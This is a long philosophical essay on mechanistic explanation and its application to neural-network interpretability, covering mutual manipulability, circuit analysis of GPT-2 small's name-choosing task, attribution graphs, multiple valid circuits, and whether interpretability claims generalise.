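A mechanistic explanation shows how the organised parts of a system produce a phenomenon. For example, when someone touches the roundworm *C. elegans* on the head, it backs up. The touch makes sensory neurons fire, and their signal passes through other neurons to the motor neurons, which make the muscles contract. Craver, Glennan and Povich use this example in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* because biologists know all the worm's neurons and how they connect. Counterfactual examples would show which touches make the worm move, but not what happens between the touch and the movement.

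The philosophers who revived this kind of explanation around 2000 are known as the new mechanists. Rabiza (2024) summarises their main ideas in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as entities, such as neurons, and activities, such as firing, with start and end conditions. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen describe it as parts and their operations, and call the approach "explaining why by explaining how". In GPT-2 small, the entities might be attention heads, and their activities might include detecting a repeated name or copying another name. The process starts with the prompt and ends with the logits.

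The organisation of a mechanism matters as much as its parts. An attention head that copies the right name is useful only if earlier heads have passed on information about which name to avoid. Each part may be a mechanism with its own parts, and explanations usually stop at parts that the field accepts without further explanation.

### Earlier causes and constituting parts

In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver distinguish two ways to explain the kidneys' ability to regulate the concentration of the blood. An etiological explanation cites earlier causes, such as how kidneys evolved or develop. A constitutive explanation describes how the kidney's parts work together now. An etiological explanation of GPT-2 small's ability to choose the right name would cite its training text, while a constitutive one would describe how the heads that detect and copy names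 work together.

A statement can explain one thing and merely redescribe another. If Anna heats a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops, the gas law helps explain why, because it relates the gas's temperature to its volume and pressure. But the law only states that gases behave this way. To explain why they do, we need an account of their molecules. Saying that a sleeping pill works because it has a "dormitive virtue" only repeats that it makes people sleep. A researcher who says that GPT-2 small answers "Mary" because it can identify the right name makes the same mistake.

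### Sketches and how-possibly explanations

A mechanism sketch is an explanation with gaps. "Some heads detect the repeated name, and this somehow makes later heads copy the other one" is a sketch because "somehow" stands in for a missing part of the mechanism. A how-possibly explanation describes a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, and a how-actually explanation describes the one that does. A sketch can be correct despite its gaps, and a how-possibly explanation can be false even if it has none. For example, a network could find the larger of two numbers by comparing them, but the one described earlier halves a total instead.

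Rabiza classes explanations of neural networks as sketches because they leave out the hardware. Strict mechanists require an explanation to include every causally relevant part, and a network is a mathematical description that many different machines can run. Rabiza replies that the hardware rarely matters to why a model gives an answer, although it can matter when speed does, as in a self-driving car. "Sketch" may even understate how complete these explanations are, because if GPT-2 small would favour "Mary" on any working computer, an explanation of that answer doesn't need to describe the computer.

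### Does more detail always help?

Critics often accuse mechanists of holding that every added detail improves an explanation. Woodward (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, attributes to Craver and David Kaplan the fairly strict view that a model explains nothing unless it includes specific details about components, such as molecular interactions. Siegel and Craver reply that a constitutive explanation must reveal something about the mechanism, but need not include everything. They also deny that this requirement makes a more detailed model more explanatory. Bechtel is more permissive still and accepts some explanations that cite only a general pattern of connections.

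Both sides can agree that irrelevant detail doesn't help. Craver holds that a good constitutive explanation includes all the relevant components and no others. Woodward would include a detail when changing it would change the outcome. The two sides still disagree about whether an explanation should include every detail that passes such a test.

Whether a component belongs in an explanation depends on which outcome we want to explain. Suppose that a head adds 0.01 to a logit difference of 4 between "Mary" and "John". Including the head improves an explanation of the exact size of the gap, but adds unnecessary detail to an explanation of why the model ranks "Mary" above "John", since the ranking would be the same without it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, similarly argue that we can interpret a network only at a chosen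 level of precision, and that an explanation at maximum precision would capture a lot of noise.

### Mutual manipulability

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test, which he called mutual manipulability, for whether a part of a system contributes to a given behaviour. The part's activity is constitutively relevant to the system's behaviour if some intervention on the part would change that behaviour, and some intervention on the behaviour would change the part's activity.

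In GPT-2 small, the first half of the test is to alter an attention head and see whether the model still chooses the right name. The second half is to engage the model in the task by giving it a sentence with a repeated name, and see whether the head's activation changes. Activation patching and ablation provide the first kind of evidence. Probing provides something close to the second, since it relates activations to properties of the input.

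Neither half of the mutual manipulability criterion is enough alone. Blood flow in the brain increases when people perform a mental task, but Craver argued that it isn't part of the mechanism, because preventing the increase would not stop them from performing the task. Similarly, information about the name remains at the position of "Mary" after a transformer's last attention layer, but removing it there would not change the model's prediction at a later position.

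### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Baumgartner and Gebharter argued in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016) that the second half of the test cannot be carried out as Craver defined it. Craver used Woodward's definition of an intervention, under which an intervention on the whole must affect the part only through the whole, but the whole cannot change unless some of its parts do.

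Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. The movement consists of potassium ions being released in certain cells, the cells losing pressure and their tissue collapsing. Releasing the ions is part of the movement, so touching the plant doesn't change the movement first and the ions as a result. In the same way, nobody can change how GPT-2 small gets from a prompt to a name without changing at least one activation. Baumgartner and Gebharter call interventions on such processes fat-handed, because they necessarily change more than one thing directly.

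This leaves mechanists with a dilemma. If wholes and parts do not cause each other, as most mechanists believe, no proper intervention on a whole is possible, so no part can pass the test. If we treat each changing with the other as evidence of causation, constitution becomes a kind of causation, which most mechanists reject.

Woodward later relaxed his conditions so that an intervention on a high-level variable may also change whatever that variable depends on. In *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, Kistler (2025) reports the objection that this change credits wholes with effects that belong to their parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead suggest using fat-handedness as evidence of constitution. If nobody can find a way to change the whole without also changing its parts, constitution may be the best explanation.

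### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and his co-authors responded in 2021 by treating the phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output. On this account, an experimenter who taps the worm's head changes the input, which is a cause of the neurons' activity and not a whole that contains the neurons, so the intervention is not fat-handed.

Their revised criterion combines three experiments. The table gives the results that would count in favour of a part.

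| Experiment | Worm | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the part and supply the input | With a neuron disabled, a tap no longer makes the worm back up | With a head ablated, the Mary and John sentence gives a smaller logit difference |
| Stimulate the part | Current in the neuron makes the worm back up without a tap | Patching in the head's activation from that sentence makes the model favour "Mary" on another |
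| Supply the input and record the part | The neuron fires when the worm is tapped and backs up | The head's activation changes when the model reads the sentence and answers "Mary" |

The activity that the experimenter produces or prevents must also be of the same kind as the one that occurs naturally, and in an overlapping range. Suppose a tap on a worm's head makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by making the same neuron fire steadily at 80 spikes a second. The two experiments concern different activities, even if she calls both "activation". Similarly, strong enough stimulation can kill a neuron, which a tap on the head does not do.

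Matching excludes only some of the unnatural activations that patching can create. In the small network that copies its input through h₃, neither h₁ nor h₂ passes all three experiments alone. Their sum passes all three, and the patched sum always has a value it could take naturally.

Craver and colleagues offer their criterion as sufficient, but a part that the network doesn't use appears to meet it. They could answer that a sum of two units isn't a part, but interpretability researchers routinely treat directions that combine many units as parts. They could also answer that the patch makes the units do a different kind of thing, but they admit that they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind.

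### Constitution as causal mediation

A part that passes these experiments lies on a causal path between the input and the output. Craver and colleagues say that constitutive relevance is therefore a kind of causal mediation, and they welcome the connection with statistical work on mediation. In *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, Şerban (2026) argues that this gives up what was supposed to be distinctive about constitution. The new criterion avoids incoherence by replacing a hierarchy of parts and wholes with a sequence of causes in time. On this view, experiments on nerve impulses that satisfy the criterion establish causal mediation, and we don't need to interpret them as showing anything else.

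Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what it would take to manipulate the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is the relation between taps and movements, tapping the worm doesn't change that relation. Changing it would require something like rewiring the worm's brain. By the same reasoning, a new prompt changes GPT-2 small's input but not how it chooses names, whereas retraining could change how it chooses. Kistler objects that the 2021 proposal leaves no levels, only causal chains among the most basic activities.

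Baumgartner and Casini also point out that the criterion cannot show that something is not a part, and Craver and colleagues accept this. Removing one kidney has little effect on the blood's concentration because the other compensates, but both kidneys are parts of the mechanism. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the axle between the pedals, is also a part, though nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating it. Redundant heads resemble the kidneys, and a head that adds the same vector on every prompt resembles the bracket. A researcher who finds no effect from patching either kind of head therefore cannot conclude that it plays no part in the mechanism. In *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, Aizawa asks whether the 2021 criterion is meant to describe what scientists do or only to state a sufficient condition.

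If Şerban is right, activation patching already tests for the relation that matters, because it came from causal mediation analysis. Interpretability researchers can then call a circuit a mechanism without defending a special relation between wholes and parts. But they do have to show that the components they found form a path from the prompt to the answer, and a list of heads with large effects doesn't show that.

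This also supports treating interventionist and mechanistic accounts as complementary. Siegel and Craver present their account as an extension of Woodward's theory to constitutive explanation, which they consider the theory's blind spot. Craver and Bechtel had earlier analysed supposed causation between levels as a combination of causation within one level and constitution between levels. Woodward treats mechanistic explanation as causal explanation that meets further conditions. If constitution is a form of mediation, the blind spot is smaller than Siegel and Craver think. The two accounts still have different roles, since interventions test each link and the mechanistic account requires the links to connect.

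### Neural networks as mechanisms

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, because training gives the parts of a network roles that no programmer planned. They think research on explainable AI has relied too much on separate methods, including counterfactual examples, for separate questions.

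One of their cases is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label would identify the cause of the error, but not why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name. This finding explains the error and helps predict others like it.

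Kästner and Crook recommend three strategies from biology. Decomposition breaks an ability into simpler functions, localisation assigns each function to a part, and recomposition rebuilds the system from what the researchers have learned. Their main example is a circuit in an image classifier that detects curves. The researchers who found it built a copy by setting the weights by hand, and the copy responded to images much as the original did. Similar behaviour alone would support only a how-possibly explanation, but the researchers had traced the copy's structure from the connections in the original, which supports a how-actually explanation.

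One objection is that neuroscientists still don't fully understand the brain after decades of using these strategies. Kästner and Crook reply that a network's weights are all known and that researchers can perform any experiment on it. They answer the objection that large models have too many parameters by arguing that patterns recur within a model and that findings may transfer to others. Full access makes experiments easier, but it doesn't guarantee that a network has a description short enough to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the existence of such a description is a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true.

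Philosophers who accept the account disagree about what it commits researchers to. Williams and colleagues think researchers should choose a decomposition of a network for how well it supports understanding, prediction and control, and they deny that any one decomposition is the true one. They compare this to biology, where researchers study cells, organs and whole animals without regarding one level as the real one. They also reject the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural research, since a part's role depends on what it contributes to the behaviour.

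Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are:

- **Model-level:** about the network itself, without the tools, prompts and other software around it.
- **Ontic:** about things that really exist in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
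- **Falsifiable:** open to refutation by evidence.

They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation give the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires each step of the explanation to match the network's activations at the corresponding layer. The explanation "Compare the two numbers and output the larger" is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to the network that halves a total.

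The stricter standard excludes more false explanations, but its results depend on what counts as a match. Flexible maps can fit even untrained networks, so researchers still have to justify the map they use. The first condition also limits the account's scope because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede, an explanation of a model may not explain an AI system that uses tools or consists of several agents.

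### Systems that are less like machines

Woodward doubts that mechanistic explanation suits every system. He considers a contraption in which pulling the handle of a toy cash register starts a chain of events that turns the page of a book. One step is that a falling golf ball pulls a string, which releases a toy bus. Three features make this a good subject for mechanistic explanation:

- **Stable links.** Many changes would stop the handle from turning the page, but each step is harder to disrupt than the whole chain.
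- **Modularity.** If someone cuts the string and pushes the bus by hand, the later steps work as before.
- **Fine-tuned organisation.** Rearranging the parts or replacing them with different ones would change what the contraption does.

Some biological systems lack these features. In a hypothetical gene network that Woodward discusses, disabling one gene changes connections throughout the network, so the description is not modular. Other systems are not finely tuned. Bacteria, for example, adjust to the level of a chemical that attracts them. Experiments support a model in which they do this over a wide range of enzyme levels. In another model, the adjustment depends on a precise balance that a modest change in one enzyme would upset. A general feature of the system may explain the bacteria's robustness better than its exact parts do. Woodward still calls this an explanation, because it identifies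 what would make a difference.

By this standard, backup heads are not a serious problem for mechanistic explanation. Woodward says that backup genes fit the account, and that biologists can find them by disabling the main gene and then altering the backup, much as Gong and colleagues did with attention heads. Cases are harder when many parts interact continuously and no separate backup exists. Woodward also suggests that if a behaviour is more stable than the links in a diagram of it, the diagram may be missing something. A researcher who breaks the main path in her circuit and finds that the model still answers correctly should likewise suspect that the circuit is incomplete.

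Whether a network is modular depends on how we describe it. GPT-2 small's weights are fixed, so ablating one head changes the inputs to later heads but not the functions they compute, and in terms of its arithmetic the network is perfectly modular. But a researcher wants to describe heads by their roles, and "this head suppresses copied names" may no longer be true once another head is ablated. She can add that condition to the description, but if every head's role depends on the state of many others, the list of conditions could become almost as hard to follow as the arithmetic.

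Williams and colleagues accept that Woodward's criticism may apply to neural networks, though they think much depends on how broadly one defines a mechanism. Woodward considers the choice of word largely a matter of terminology, and says that systems can be more or less machine-like. One behaviour of a language model might therefore depend on a precise arrangement of a few attention heads, while another persists under almost any local change. A researcher would have to intervene on each to find out.

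## Circuit analysis as mechanistic explanation

Researchers usually look for mechanisms in a neural network through circuit analysis. They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a part of this graph that produces a given behaviour. To see what a circuit does on its own, researchers ablate the rest of the network and run it.

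The best-known example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for choosing between Mary and John. Their 2022 paper was, to their knowledge, the most detailed attempt yet to trace a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. Current models are far larger, but researchers still test new methods on this task.

### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards with path patching, taking the replacement signals from sentences with three unrelated names. By changing what each head sends directly to the logits, they found that three late heads, which attend mainly to the right name, strongly favour "Mary". To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed many names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time,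 compared with under 20% for an average head.

The next step was to find out why these heads attend to "Mary". Patching the signals that control where they attend revealed four earlier heads, and patching the inputs of those four revealed heads that detect the second "John". The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Position where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went", after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
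| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Do the same job by using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Final "to" | Fetch this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads (3) | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | Final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
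| Backup name mover heads (8) | Final "to" | Take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

To confirm that the S-inhibition heads fetch mainly a position, Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads using sentences in which the repeated name first appeared in a different place. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect.

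### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by setting every other head to its average activation on the three-name sentences. Averaging over the ordinary sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, because every ordinary sentence repeats a name.

Faithfulness compares the circuit's performance with the model's. The circuit alone reaches a mean logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56.

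A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. If either of two redundant paths is enough for the answer, a circuit containing only one is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that path from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model carries on. Wang and colleagues therefore define completeness by removing the same set of heads, K, from both. If F is the mean logit difference, C the circuit and M the model, then

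|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every K. It was small when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and the sets that revealed this mixed heads from several groups in ways that nobody has explained.

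Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter once some other set of heads has been removed. Every head met this criterion with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, although some effects were not much larger.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full circuit was off by 0.46. But the simpler circuit did much worse on completeness when whole groups of heads were removed, so choosing by faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete explanation.

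Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that mislead the model. If GPT-2 small relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without the circuit.

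### Automated discovery

Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so most researchers now use algorithms. ACDC, an early one, starts with the whole graph and tests one edge at a time. It sends the corrupted signal along that edge and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If they change by less than a chosen threshold, it deletes the edge. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

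Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effects of all edges together. It multiplies the difference between the corrupted and clean signals by the slope of the output with respect to the signal. If corruption lowers a signal from 3 to 1 and the output rises by 0.5 per unit of signal, the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 = −1. The estimate is exact only if the output responds linearly, so the variant EAP-IG averages the slope over several intermediate points. A third approach attaches an adjustable weight to each edge and trains the weights to keep few edges while preserving the behaviour.

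Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark for comparing these methods, and found that attribution and trained weights worked best. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a later round of results. The benchmark asks for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and scores each by

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

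where m is the logit difference and "nothing" means that every component is ablated. It then combines the scores in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and lower is better.

CPR and CMD can disagree because f can exceed 1, which happens when a circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. Suppose f is 0.5 over half the range of circuit sizes and 1.5 over the other half. The CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that always match the model, but the CMD is 0.5. CMD is the more relevant measure for explaining how the model works. The table gives the best CMD that Arad and colleagues list for Llama-3.1 8B, the largest model in the benchmark.

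| Task | Random circuits | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| School science questions, easy | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| School science questions, hard | 0.74 | 0.18 |

Newer methods have improved on these baselines. Compared with the methods in the original benchmark, the one in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) had the lowest CMD on three of the five Llama tasks and the second lowest on the other two. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two methods, JuntaLearner and Matryoshka Attribution. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR on the benchmark, mostly because its circuits scored above the full model. JuntaLearner had the lower CMD, which is the better result on that metric.

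The circuit with the higher faithfulness score may not be the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size that the same method had found for the same task, and the worse circuit sometimes scored higher. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package, therefore evaluates circuits in six ways, including by checking whether the search finds the same circuit again on resampled data.

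### A graph for a single prompt

Heads and layers are coarse parts that do different jobs on different texts. Single neurons are hard to interpret too, since many respond to several unrelated concepts. At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, responded by building a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward layers. Its units are called features, and a penalty during training keeps most of them at zero on any given input.
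2. Put these features in place of the feed-forward layers to get a replacement model.
3. For one prompt, add back whatever the features failed to reproduce as fixed error terms, and hold the attention patterns at their values in the original model.
4. Draw an attribution graph. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times the weight of the connection, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contribute 1 to the second feature's input.
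5. Prune the graph. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group related features by hand.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might do this through a memorised connection between the two cities, or by first identifying the state as Texas. The graph contains both a direct route and a route through features for Texas.

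Lindsey and colleagues tested the two-step route by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected. When they instead suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention in causal abstraction, because the two-step algorithm predicts which wrong answer should appear.

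Anthropic released tools for the method in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe versions by several groups for open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It is less clear whether researchers need learned features for this work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that circuits of ordinary neurons can be small too. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons for locating an algorithm's variables.

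### Is the explanation about the model or its replacement?

Ameisen and colleagues built replacement models for an 18-layer test model. The largest predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts, excluding those on which the original was wrong or very confident. Adding the error terms makes the match exact on the prompt under study, but only by construction.

Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement to an approximation of a curve near one point. At x = 3, the straight line 6x − 9 has the same value and slope as x². At x = 4, the line gives 15 and the curve 16, and at x = 10, the line gives 51 and the curve 100. Similarly, the replacement can give the right answer on one prompt but respond differently from the model when someone changes an activation. An attribution graph is therefore a how-possibly explanation of the original model, and only interventions on that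 model can turn it into a how-actually explanation.

Some interventions are weaker tests than they look. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that the direct effects predicted before that layer will appear. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, which are not guaranteed. The output "Sacramento" is good evidence by this standard, but it supports only the step through Texas, not every arrow in the graph. They also suppress features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values, so an effect could go through a route the model doesn't normally use.

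The graphs also don't explain why attention moves information from one position to another, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. On the sentence about Mary and John, a graph could show that the name movers copied "Mary" to the end, but it would miss how the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

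### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

When a circuit passes every test, researchers tend to call it "the" circuit for the task, which assumes that no incompatible explanation would also pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could try every possible circuit.

One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR from simpler steps. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either holds. These two algorithms always give the same output, but their intermediate results differ. When both inputs are 0, the first algorithm's check that they are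 not both 1 succeeds, but both of the second algorithm's checks fail.

Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that pass in two ways:

- Starting from circuits, they found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. For each one, an average of about 536 assignments of logical operations to neurons fitted the activations, which gives 45,543 explanations.
- Starting from algorithms, they tested only the two above and found 159 ways to align them with the network's neurons, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect alignments.

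The number of explanations grew with network size. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number from the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to four operations. The circuit-first search was also lenient, because it tested only whether a subnetwork gave the right answers on its own. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would exclude a circuit that left out a redundant path, but it would not determine which logical operation a neuron performs.

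It is hard to know how far this applies to language models, because nobody can list all their possible circuits. Makou and colleagues investigated this by extracting 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompt contains five tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and the model should repeat the target. They used five conditions, drawing the tokens either from one of four bands of frequency in the training data or from a mixture of all four, and ran ACDC three times for each model and condition.

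The circuits looked specialised for common or rare words. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of the edges that appeared in either. But two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from the search. What the circuits did was much more alike:

- Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters.
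- Edges found in only one condition improved performance in the other conditions 81–97% as much as in their own.
- In the models above 70 million parameters, swapping internal activations between frequency bands produced the predicted output at least 94% of the time.

The circuits are not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words. To check that their method could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on the first token. Edges specific to one task gave no benefit on the other.

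When researchers isolate a circuit loosely, it can look nearly faithful because of connections that the explanation leaves out. Suppose that a head sends its output to ten later components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections. A strict evaluation passes the clean signal through that connection alone, while the looser evaluation that most studies use passes it through all ten. For the edges common to all five conditions, switching to the looser evaluation raised accuracy by between 22 and 85 percentage points, with the biggest increase in the largest model, from about 12% to 97%.

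### Does it matter that several explanations pass?

One reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, require an explanation to be compositional, which means that we can work out what the whole does from what the parts do and how they connect. It must also describe each part well enough for someone to reconstruct what that part computes. Among the explanations that qualify, we should choose the most concise. They measure conciseness by description length:

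total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs.

Gauderis and colleagues set a limit on error and then choose the shortest explanation within it. Suppose that explanation A takes 100 bits and needs 50 bits of corrections, while B takes 60 bits and needs 120. If we allow 60 bits of corrections, only A qualifies. If we allow 150, both qualify and we choose B because it is shorter, even though A has the smaller total (150 bits against 180). Gauderis and colleagues accept that the user sets the limit and that complexity depends partly on who is interpreting. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they ask why we should dismiss a quite different explanation because it has one extra node.

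Another reply is to treat some explanations as the same. Sun and Toneva count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This principle suits Makou and colleagues' circuits, because the heads known to carry out copying are mostly in the edges that all conditions share, and the circuits differ mainly in the connections around them. It doesn't remove the ambiguity about XOR, because some networks implement one algorithm and not the other. Sun and Toneva's test also relies on a known circuit, so its result may depend on which of several circuits the researcher starts with.

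Redundancy may also be part of what needs explaining. If a network really has two paths to an answer, a complete explanation includes both. Wang and colleagues took this view when they included the backup heads. For the Pythia models, Makou and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with real redundancy but does not establish it. Removing any one circuit reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero, so the circuits can't be independent paths to the answer. Any redundancy must be in the connections around a shared core. The practical response is to run the search several times and keep the edges that recur.

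Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the requirement that an explanation be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different quantities but make the same predictions. If a researcher only wants to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets her do so may be enough. This is reasonable for an interventionist, but a mechanist wants to know which steps the network takes.

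### How far circuits meet the mechanistic standard

The circuit for choosing between two names comes closest to a full mechanistic explanation. Wang and colleagues identify its parts, describe what each group does and how the groups connect in order, and support this with interventions on the model itself. Their account of the main route is therefore a how-actually explanation, but their account of the whole circuit is still a sketch. They left every feed-forward layer intact, and the model cannot do the task if all those after the first are ablated. They also do not know what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John".

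An automatically discovered circuit meets less of the standard for mechanistic explanation. It identifies parts and connections, and ablation can show that they matter, but someone still has to work out what each one does. Until then, the circuit only shows where a mechanism might be. Attribution graphs do assign a role to each labelled feature, but they contain error terms that nobody can interpret and don't explain attention.

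Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirement that an explanation describe things that really exist in the network is harder to meet. Heads and neurons exist, and interventions can show that they matter. But for the XOR network, thousands of assignments of logical operations to the same neurons passed the same tests, so passing them does not show that the network uses any particular one. This would not trouble Williams and colleagues, who deny that a network has one true decomposition. To say which algorithm a network runs, a researcher needs a further test, such as whether the explanation correctly predicts what happens on inputs not used to find it.

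## Whether an explanation holds on new inputs

Wang and colleagues used sentences with two names to find their circuit for choosing between "Mary" and "John". The circuit may not explain what GPT-2 small does on sentences with three names. Similarly, an activation change that makes a model refuse one harmful request may have no effect on another. Woodward would call this a question about invariance, but researchers still have to find out how far each result extends.

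In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that findings often fail on new inputs because researchers claimed more than their experiments supported. They sort claims by Pearl's three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) and say that evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next.

### Three results about refusal

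Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. The table shows what Joshi and colleagues think a researcher may conclude from three results about refusal.

| Level | Result | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
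| Intervention | Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, a certain change to the activations would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked on that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

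The first result doesn't rule out that an earlier layer encodes something else, such as violent vocabulary, that affects both these activations and the refusals. Changing the activations directly tests this possibility. But the second result is usually an average, which can hide opposite effects on different prompts, and only the third result concerns a particular prompt.

To see how often researchers overstate their results, Joshi and colleagues had language models compare the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method reached, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. The scale is debatable because it puts "the circuit" at the counterfactual level for implying uniqueness, although Joshi and colleagues say elsewhere that failing to establish uniqueness is not a mismatch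 of levels.

### What the evidence can settle

An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a researcher's question. "The effect of this vector on refusal" is too vague to be an estimand, because the effect depends on the prompts, the strength of the vector and how refusal is measured. Asiaee uses a network that classifies handwritten digits to show how much such choices matter. A compressed version, with 256 units in one layer instead of 512, agreed with the original in 98% of tests that swapped each unit with probability 0.1, but in only 56% when the probability was 0.5.

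An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Someone who only looks at and weighs them cannot tell which one is magnetised, but someone with a magnet can. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence rules out all but one value. Weighing a filing identifies its weight but not whether it is magnetised.

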